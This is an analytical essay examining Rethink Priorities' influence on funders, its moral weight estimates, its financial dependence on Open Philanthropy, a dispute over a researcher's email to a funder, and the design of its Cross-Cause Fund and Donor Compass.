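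In the survey, research on whether invertebrates are sentient changed the beliefs of 13 respondents, but 22 said it hadn't changed what they did. The work on corporate campaigns for animals, a much more practical subject, influenced ten actions, the most of any research covered, and two of those were donations. Wildeford says the invertebrate research later led to grants, so a survey taken in its first year was probably too early to capture its main effect.

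Research can reach the right people without leading to action. Rethink Priorities (2019) described how Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps found new charities, had cited Rethink Priorities' work on whether companies keep their animal welfare promises. Charity Entrepreneurship then made getting companies to honour cage-free pledges one of its top ideas for a new charity, but nobody started one.

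Rethink Priorities repeated the survey in 2020 and got replies from 70 of 131 people. It didn't publish the results, but offered its analysis to funders who wanted to vet it. It said it found interviews with decision-makers more helpful. In 2021 it reported, based on its next round of interviews, that it had improved at least one important decision for about half of its stakeholders. For about a quarter it was too early to say, and for the remaining quarter it had "failed to be useful" in the way it had hoped.

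That is some of the better evidence available, because it includes failures and the organisation had promised the interviewees confidentiality. But Rethink Priorities interviewed its own contacts, didn't say how many, and judged for itself what counted as an improvement. The stakeholders included charities as well as funders, so an improved decision needn't have involved a grant. Some interviewees said that the organisation sometimes spent a lot of time on analysis that wasn't relevant to any important decision.

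### What the funders have written

Open Philanthropy has paid for research several times with the stated aim of improving its own choices. Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research* (2021) records two grants totalling $315,500. The work "may help" Open Philanthropy compare opportunities in farm animal welfare, prioritise across causes, and update the assumptions behind how it divides money between moral outlooks. Open Philanthropy wrote that the results of a $418,500 contract on possible new cause areas "may help us investigate and prioritize". It was a little firmer about two later grants totalling $670,000, partly for global health research, writing that the work "will help inform our own cause prioritization".

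Because these are all predictions, they show that Open Philanthropy thought the questions mattered to its decisions and trusted Rethink Priorities to answer them, but they can't show what it did with the answers. Sometimes Open Philanthropy gives no reason for a grant. When it recommended $2.1 million for most of the organisation's research programmes and IAPS, it only listed what the money would support.

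Repeat purchases are better evidence, because the buyer has seen the earlier work. Open Philanthropy ordered about 18 (78%) of the 23 commissioned reports that the global health team had completed by mid-2023. A client that got nothing from the first few would probably have stopped ordering them. But a grantmaker can have good reasons to buy research that rarely changes a grant, such as saving staff time or checking a plan that is probably right. Rethink Priorities itself was cautious, saying it believed these reports had "likely increased the scope" of the programmes Open Philanthropy considered.

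Open Philanthropy may also be paying for the organisation's influence on other people. In March 2025 it recommended up to $1.5 million over three years for the global health team. The grant text, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, places the money under a programme that helps people use their careers and donations to do good, whereas the earlier $670,000 came under global health and wellbeing. Open Philanthropy also agreed to match up to $400,000 of unrestricted donations to the team through 2027. This looks more like support for a service to donors in general than a fee for advice.

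Other funders have explained their grants even less. Grantable, a grants database, lists $276,000 from Founders Pledge in 2023 for the AI governance and existential security teams, described only as general support. In 2020 Rethink Priorities said that its growth outside animal welfare relied too heavily on EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds within effective altruism, so Open Philanthropy wasn't the only willing funder. There seems to be no published outside assessment of whether the AI work changed any funder's decision. *The Economist*'s use of the Digital Consciousness Model shows that journalists found it interesting, but not that it influenced funders.

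Some smaller cases are easier to trace. D-Prize, which funds new social ventures, asks applicants to tackle particular challenges. Rethink Priorities' global health team examined whether two existing challenges, on distributing the drug misoprostol and on immunisation reminders, were still cost-effective. It also suggested new ones, including kangaroo care, in which a parent holds a premature baby skin to skin. According to Davis and colleagues, the findings supported D-Prize's calls for proposals in late 2025. An outsider could compare the advice with those calls, though only D-Prize knows what it would have chosen without the advice.

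Other endorsements are weaker evidence of changed decisions. A director at The Nature Conservancy in Alaska praised the team's report on climate projects and looked forward to using it, which shows satisfaction but not yet an effect on decisions. Rethink Priorities' *GHD Impact Update* links to a footnote on GiveWell's website, presumably because GiveWell cites its work there. A citation shows that somebody at GiveWell read the research, but not that GiveWell recommended a different charity as a result.

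One of the clearest citations by a decision-maker came from a legislature, not a funder. A commission of Chile's Chamber of Deputies consulted Rethink Priorities' animal welfare director about a bill to recognise animals as sentient, then advanced the bill and cited the organisation in its report.

### Who uses the moral weights?

The moral weight research is a good test because a major funder paid for it, it was meant to affect how that funder divided its money, and the results are public. In 2021 it involved three researchers and seven contractors from fields including philosophy, entomology and economics. The main product is a set of "welfare ranges", which estimate how good or bad an animal's experiences can be compared with a human's.

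Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have changed its approach in response, at least at first. Davis wrote on the EA Forum in 2023 that, as far as he was aware, it hadn't adopted the kind of approach his organisation had suggested in any of its major work on comparing causes, including moral weight. This is fairly strong evidence, because Davis had good reason to report any success. Neither he nor the grant page gives a reason. Open Philanthropy may have rejected the estimates, or accepted them but had other reasons to keep its budget as it was.

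Other organisations have apparently made more use of the welfare ranges. Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on Rethink Priorities' animal work, wrote under Davis and colleagues' 2025 post that he understood Animal Charity Evaluators and Ambitious Impact to use them. He thought the Animal Welfare Fund might too, and that Coefficient Giving sometimes used them as a robustness check. This is second-hand, but it fits with what Davis said, because a funder can check its conclusions against the ranges without adopting them.

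If Grilo is right, the estimates can affect funding less directly, through Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, and Ambitious Impact (formerly Charity Entrepreneurship), which chooses which new charities to help start. Donors who follow a recommendation may never have heard of welfare ranges. To know how much money the estimates redirected, we would need to know what the two organisations would have chosen with different estimates.

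The research has influenced opinion. Wildeford, one of the organisation's founders, said in 2023 that it had convinced some people in effective altruism that work on shrimp or insects was more cost-effective than that of The Humane League, which campaigns for farmed animals. He disagreed, given the donation opportunities then available, and gave The Humane League $1,000 of his own money.

Grilo's main objection is that the estimates are far more uncertain than their users assume. The published figure for a shrimp is 8% of a human's welfare range. Grilo thinks users treat this as correct to within a factor of ten, meaning between 0.8% and 80%. But he considers one in a million a reasonable guess too, because a shrimp has roughly a millionth as many neurons as a human. That guess is 80,000 times lower than the published figure, so a shrimp project that seemed to avert the equivalent of a year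 of human ill health for $1 would instead cost $80,000 for the same benefit. It would go from far better than GiveWell's recommended charities to far worse.

The neuron ratio is also questionable, because it assumes that the capacity to suffer grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Many neurons in a human brain do things like coordinate movement, which has no obvious bearing on how much pain hurts. Grilo calls the ratio only one possible best guess. His broader point still holds, because an error far smaller than 80,000-fold could reverse a choice between helping shrimp and helping chickens. Such an error matters much less in a choice between two shrimp projects, where the same weight applies to both.

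Hannah Tookey replied for Rethink Priorities in January 2026 that the organisation had no project planned to reduce the uncertainty but might consider one later in the year. She said that working out what it should involve would cost about $2,000. She did not address the neuron argument. Grilo offered to give the $2,000 himself. Tookey said she would email him, and in March he was still asking whether she planned to.

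In May 2026 Rethink Priorities announced its own Cross-Cause Fund, which may soon let it apply its comparisons more directly. If the fund follows the research, its grants should be much easier to trace to particular findings than an outside funder's, although donors might have given the same money to similar causes anyway.

### Cost per output and outside review

Without a reliable measure of influence, some people have tried to judge the organisation by how much research it produces for the money. In the 2023 question session, James Özden counted 32 pieces published in 2022, guessed that clients had kept about as many private, and divided the $10.7 million the organisation had raised by 64. He found the result, about $167,000 per piece, surprisingly high.

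Wildeford corrected both numbers. Most of the $10.7 million was for 2023, and core programmes had spent about $6.8 million in 2022. Dividing that by his rough count of over 100 pieces gives an average of at most $68,000 each. The organisation's lifetime average is similar. By mid-2023 it had spent about $14 million on more than 225 published and unpublished projects, or around $62,000 each.

Wildeford called the number of outputs a "vanity metric", and he was right that it is a poor measure of value. Some reports take more than a year of full-time work and others two weeks or less. The count also depends on what the organisation includes. Davis and colleagues report 180 outputs for 2025. Dividing core spending of $5.75 million by that number gives a cost of only $32,000 per output, but the count includes IAPS's work and the spending figure excludes its expenses.

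Özden had also asked whether the organisation weighs a study's expected value against its cost before choosing to do it. Wildeford didn't answer this directly. The organisation could in principle use its model for valuing research that way, but there is little evidence on how likely a funder is to change its decision.

An outside review could help with that. When another reader asked about a review by Animal Charity Evaluators, Wildeford said Rethink Priorities had considered one a few times and declined. Staff time was limited, and he worried about how an audience interested in animals would view an organisation that also worked on many other things. He also liked that the two organisations could criticise each other's research, and feared this would become complicated if one formally reviewed the other. He said they would consider a review in future years.

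The last reason is fair, but it applies to almost anyone qualified to judge the work, since the people who know it best tend to be Rethink Priorities' clients, funders or collaborators. Animal Charity Evaluators would not have been a fully detached judge anyway. It already worked closely with Rethink Priorities and, if Grilo is right, now relies on the welfare ranges in its own evaluations.

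## Can it advise freely the funders who pay it?

Rethink Priorities' clients and its funders are largely the same organisations. Under its theory of change, research does good mainly when a funder changes its plans, so the most valuable report may be one that finds a funder's favourite programme weak. If that funder also pays the researchers' salaries, the researchers have a reason to soften the finding or avoid the question. Wildeford said the organisation had to "follow the money" in choosing which subjects to study, but money could also affect what it concludes.

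### How much depends on one client?

In late 2023, Rethink Priorities answered a question on the EA Forum about its researchers' independence. It said that its largest client had provided about 47% of its income that year, and that it expected the share to be between 40% and 60% in 2024. It didn't name the client, but Open Philanthropy is the obvious candidate. Around the same time, Rethink Priorities counted more than 40 reports that Open Philanthropy and GiveWell had commissioned, and Open Philanthropy was also recommending large grants to it.

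Rethink Priorities called this dependence important but overstated, because "some version of RP would still survive" if the client left. That is probably true, since it outlasted Good Ventures' withdrawal from invertebrate and wild animal work in 2024. But people deciding how to word a report may care more about whether their colleagues keep their jobs than whether the organisation survives.

There doesn't seem to be a newer public figure for the largest client's share. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) shows $18.0 million in contributions for 2024, only $1.5 million (8%) of it unrestricted. These totals include sponsored projects, so they don't show how much the core organisation depends on any funder.

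Tax filings are also little help in working out Open Philanthropy's share of Rethink Priorities' funding. Grantable's database records $42.5 million in grants to Rethink Priorities between 2020 and 2024, including $6.9 million from Good Ventures and $21.0 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The community foundation passes on money at the request of donors, whom the database doesn't identify. Good Ventures directly gave 16% of the total. If Open Philanthropy also directed all the community foundation's grants, the combined share would be 66%.

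Reserves are a better sign of Rethink Priorities' independence than its number of clients, which Davis and colleagues put at 84 for 2025, because one client could still provide half the income. Net assets without donor restrictions rose from about $1.0 million to $4.7 million during 2024. The higher figure would cover a little under three months of spending at that year's rate, which would give managers some time to adjust if a large funder left.

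### The stated safeguards

In the same forum answer, the organisation said that none of its contracts let a client veto publication, and that it wouldn't sign one that did. It turns down clients who only want their existing beliefs confirmed, and says it has had "many" such requests. It knew of no institutional client that had opposed something it wanted to publish. It was also looking for more clients and individual donors, partly to protect its independence.

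Turning down paid work costs Rethink Priorities money, and the ban on client vetoes is worth having, but the ban makes an exception for confidential information. Partly because of that exception, Rethink Priorities was leaving a little over half of its research unpublished in 2023. A client that fears an unwelcome answer can ask for confidentiality at the start instead of seeking a veto later.

Contracts also cover only a small part of Rethink Priorities' revenue. Fees, mostly for research, came to $1.9 million in 2024, or 9% of the total. Most of the rest came from grants and donations, and a funder who dislikes the advice can choose not to renew a grant.

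Some evidence suggests that Rethink Priorities can disagree with its largest funder without losing its grants. It published its moral weight research, Open Philanthropy didn't adopt the approach, and the grants continued. But that research supported spending more on animals, which many Rethink Priorities staff work on. Staff would find it harder to tell a funder to spend less on the field they work in.

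### The email about wild animals

Saulius Šimčikas, who researched animal advocacy at Rethink Priorities for four years, described a similar case in the same forum thread. Open Philanthropy had emailed several people to ask about a possible grant for wild animal welfare, the effort to improve the lives of animals in nature. He spent about half an hour listing arguments for and against, and recommended making the grant. He also wrote that effective altruists shouldn't fund many researchers in the field, because he didn't think it was "a very promising cause area". Open Philanthropy later said his reply had helped it decide.

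According to Šimčikas, Rethink Priorities gave that sentence as one of its reasons for asking him to resign. He said he was told the sentence was not okay because Open Philanthropy was one of the main funders of the organisation's wild animal work. He added that this was perhaps the only such incident in his four years there.

He later gave a less dramatic account. He had already told Rethink Priorities that he wanted to leave in three months, and then the person he was supposed to work with closely during that time no longer wanted to work with him. He thought this was the main reason the organisation asked him to go immediately, and wrote that "it makes sense".

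Davis replied that neither the email nor the disagreement about wild animals was the reason for the resignation, and declined to discuss the details in public. The two accounts differ on whether the email played any part, and outsiders can't tell which is right. Davis didn't say whether anyone had reprimanded Šimčikas for the email, but he defended the policy behind such a complaint.

Under that policy, managers should know beforehand if a researcher plans to send a funder something implying that one of a department's main funders should seriously reduce or end its support. They should also know roughly what the message will say. Davis's reasons were that managers need to be prepared and that a funder shouldn't mistake one employee's view for the organisation's. He also thought Rethink Priorities should sometimes speak to its most important donors "with a unified voice".

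### What does the policy filter out?

Šimčikas objected that the policy makes only unfavourable opinions harder to express. He said nobody would have minded if he had written that he was excited about wild animal research, but to write the opposite he would have had to ask his manager's manager's manager whether he could risk the organisation's funding. He thought he might instead have ignored Open Philanthropy's email and gone back to his report on aquatic noise.

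Suppose five researchers have a favourable view of a field and five have an unfavourable one. If all five supporters answer a funder's email but three of the sceptics decide it isn't worth the trouble, the funder gets five replies in favour and two against. The funder will think most experts support the field when they are evenly split, even though everyone who replied was honest.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and sometimes acts as a funder, called the policy "a very substantial tax on sharing information with funders". He had assumed that he could ask researchers about Rethink Priorities' programmes without them having to tell anyone. He thought that even having to report the conversation afterwards would often discourage people from speaking.

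Wildeford answered that reasonable people could disagree, and that an organisation of about 70 people needs policies that would make no sense for Lightcone, which has about seven. Size does make coordination harder, but as another commenter pointed out, it also makes the confusion Davis feared less likely, because an experienced funder won't mistake a junior researcher's personal opinion for the organisation's position. A sentence at the top of the email saying that the view is personal would solve most of the problem.

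A better argument for the policy is that a researcher can be wrong about a field, and colleagues whose jobs depend on the grant should have a chance to respond. But copying them on the email to the funder would be enough for that. Advance notice also lets managers try to talk the researcher out of sending the email. Even if they never do, a researcher who expects an awkward conversation may not write it.

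The policy can also make favourable advice less useful. A commenter who practises law said that a funder who knew about the policy would learn little from a researcher's reply that contained no criticism. They suggested publishing the policy, letting employees forward a funder's question to management without penalty, and normally letting them attach their own views unedited. These changes would have few downsides and would still let the organisation state its own position. Rethink Priorities doesn't appear to have published the full policy since then.

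### Publishing in a personal capacity

Rethink Priorities says it has always let staff publish work in their own names when managers won't publish it. Šimčikas's experience supports this. His assignment was to find the best way to help wild animals, but he struggled and began writing about why it was so difficult. His manager agreed to publish the results under the organisation's name, but Davis overruled the decision.

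Davis says the leadership wasn't convinced by the reasoning and that Open Philanthropy wasn't a factor. Šimčikas remembers Davis objecting that the articles were basically opinion pieces and wanting work closer to academic publications. The two explanations are different but compatible. Davis gave detailed comments on the drafts and let Šimčikas finish them during working hours, though Šimčikas chose to take unpaid leave. A commenter who had suspected a conflict of interest read this and called it "good management of a difficult situation".

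The freedom to publish personally protects public debate, but the dispute was about a private answer to a funder's question. Open Philanthropy had written to Šimčikas's work address, so he assumed he was representing Rethink Priorities. If researchers can criticise a field on a public forum but must warn managers before criticising it to its main funder, they are less free in the conversation most likely to affect a grant. Personal publication also removes the organisation's name, which many readers rely on when they lack time to check the reasoning.

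Šimčikas later said he had pushed the issue much further than he intended. He feared it might matter more in theory than in practice, and suggested an anonymous survey of employees at effective altruist organisations to find out whether his case was isolated. Such a survey would provide much better evidence than one disputed departure.

### Who paid for the comparisons between causes?

Šimčikas also feared that the organisation would hesitate to publish conclusions about cross-cause prioritization that could threaten its funding for whole departments. Davis replied that funders did not influence its conclusions on such questions. Šimčikas then asked whether a researcher who decided that AI safety was more important than every other cause could freely tell funders so. Davis doesn't appear to have answered that in the thread.

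Davis reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had contributed about $315,000 to moral weight research in 2021 and $15,000 in 2023 to make a book on the subject free to read. Rethink Priorities spent about $603,000 more on public moral weight work over those years, using money from individual donors and unrestricted funds. Open Philanthropy therefore funded about 35% of the total.

Open Philanthropy's share of the Worldview Investigations Team's public work in 2023 was much smaller. The team expected to spend about $900,000 that year, including $210,000 from Open Philanthropy. Of that $210,000, $152,000 paid for private work on Open Philanthropy's own priorities, and $58,000 went towards a public model for comparing causes. The $58,000 was about 8% of the $748,000 spent on public work, in line with Davis's "less than 10%". Davis said that Rethink Priorities had thought of these projects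 itself, and that they wouldn't have gone ahead when they did without its insistence.

These figures are good evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't order the conclusions. They are weaker evidence that the team could ignore Open Philanthropy's interests, because a report that annoyed the funder could still endanger its grants to Rethink Priorities' other departments. The figures also only go up to 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* names Worldview Investigations among the programmes that a $2.1 million grant would support.

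One commenter was more worried about Rethink Priorities becoming too influential in this field than about any particular funder. The commenter's preferred protection was a second organisation of similar ability that could correct Rethink Priorities' errors. Their second choice was a guarantee of free expression that an outside party could enforce, and they valued the organisation's own promises far less.

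### Do the researchers' sympathies tilt the results?

Even researchers under no financial pressure may favour the causes that attracted them to the work. A commenter named Jeff argued that people rarely study the moral value of animals in depth unless they already value animals unusually highly, and that a group chosen without regard to such views would reach conclusions less favourable to animals. Davis replied that people who study foreign aid probably care more about foreigners than the average American does, but nobody would correct their findings to match the average American's views. He thought researchers should weigh the evidence directly and not take anyone's initial opinions very seriously.

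The analogy shows why public opinion is a poor standard, but the worry remains. Researchers who start with similar views can make similar mistakes, and they have few hard facts to correct them about how much a shrimp can suffer. Nick Laing raised related concerns in *Is RP's Moral Weights Project Too Animal Friendly*. The project replied that its welfare ranges are moral weights only under "certain (controversial) assumptions". A funder who uses them as moral weights therefore accepts those assumptions.

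The question became more pressing in May 2026, when Rethink Priorities (2026) announced its Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among eight other funds using a model that combines 14 worldviews. Laing asked the AI model Claude to rank the research team's interests, and reported that half of the team had been strong advocates for animals while none seemed to have a special interest in global health. He considered the work high quality, but thought that so many subjective choices required a more balanced team. He also pointed out that Davis had been a manager of the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which was due to receive 13% of the money.

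Davis replied that no effective altruist organisation was unbiased on this question, including his own, which was why it published its assumptions. He said the people Laing had listed were not the main contributors. Carmen van Schoubroeck, who led the project, had started out in global health research, and Davis had chosen some of the inputs himself. He asked critics to point to specific numbers they thought were wrong. Laing answered that he had taken the names from the team page linked from the fund's website, and that a team's background matters when good researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

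Davis is right that a faulty assumption is better evidence of bias than someone's CV. But outsiders need a lot of time to find one in a model this complicated, and Laing noted that no other group was doing comparable work. Davis said he had heard complaints of bias from supporters of all three cause areas, and acknowledged that this didn't make any of them wrong.

The fund also has a financial conflict of interest, apart from its staff's backgrounds. In its announcement, Rethink Priorities disclosed that it had received grants from Longview Philanthropy, the EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Navigation Fund and Coefficient Giving, and had done commissioned research for GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. Those organisations run seven of the eight funds that the model supports, the exception being Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity. Rethink Priorities says that nobody outside it helped choose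 the funds, and in such a small field, good funds with no connection to it would be hard to find. Still, it now recommends that donors give to organisations that have paid it, so outside checks on its cost-effectiveness estimates would be especially valuable.

### The fund's AI discount and the Donor Compass

Davis set one of the model's less certain inputs using his own judgement. Chris Leong doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare when AI might soon make current projects irrelevant. Davis explained that the model already cuts the estimated cost-effectiveness of work outside AI by 40%. When Leong asked where that number came from, Davis said he had chosen it after informally consulting several people, including some at AI companies. He hoped to replace it with a formal survey or a panel of experts.

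He says raising the discount to 90% would not move much more money to AI. Each fund does less good per dollar as it grows, and some of the worldviews avoid long-shot bets however large the potential benefit. The discount also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons, so raising it would reduce the total for global catastrophic risks.

The Donor Compass, a short quiz based on the same model, suggests how donors might divide their giving according to their own values. Vasco Grilo criticised the choices in its first question. One answer is that only humans matter, which gives animals zero moral weight. The next lowest option gives a shrimp 0.1% of the moral weight of a human, a thousand times Grilo's guess of one in a million. A donor who shares that guess must either ignore animals or value shrimp far more than they think is right.

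Davis agreed that more low options could be valuable. He said the team had simplified the quiz after feedback from early testers and might need to adjust it, and he recommended the advanced mode to people with detailed views. Grilo wondered whether any of the testers had shared his view, and argued that the default answers should cover the range of reasonable disagreement. Grilo has a good point, since donors without detailed opinions are most likely to rely on the defaults. The gap doesn't clearly favour animals, though, because some donors who value animals very little will round down to zero.
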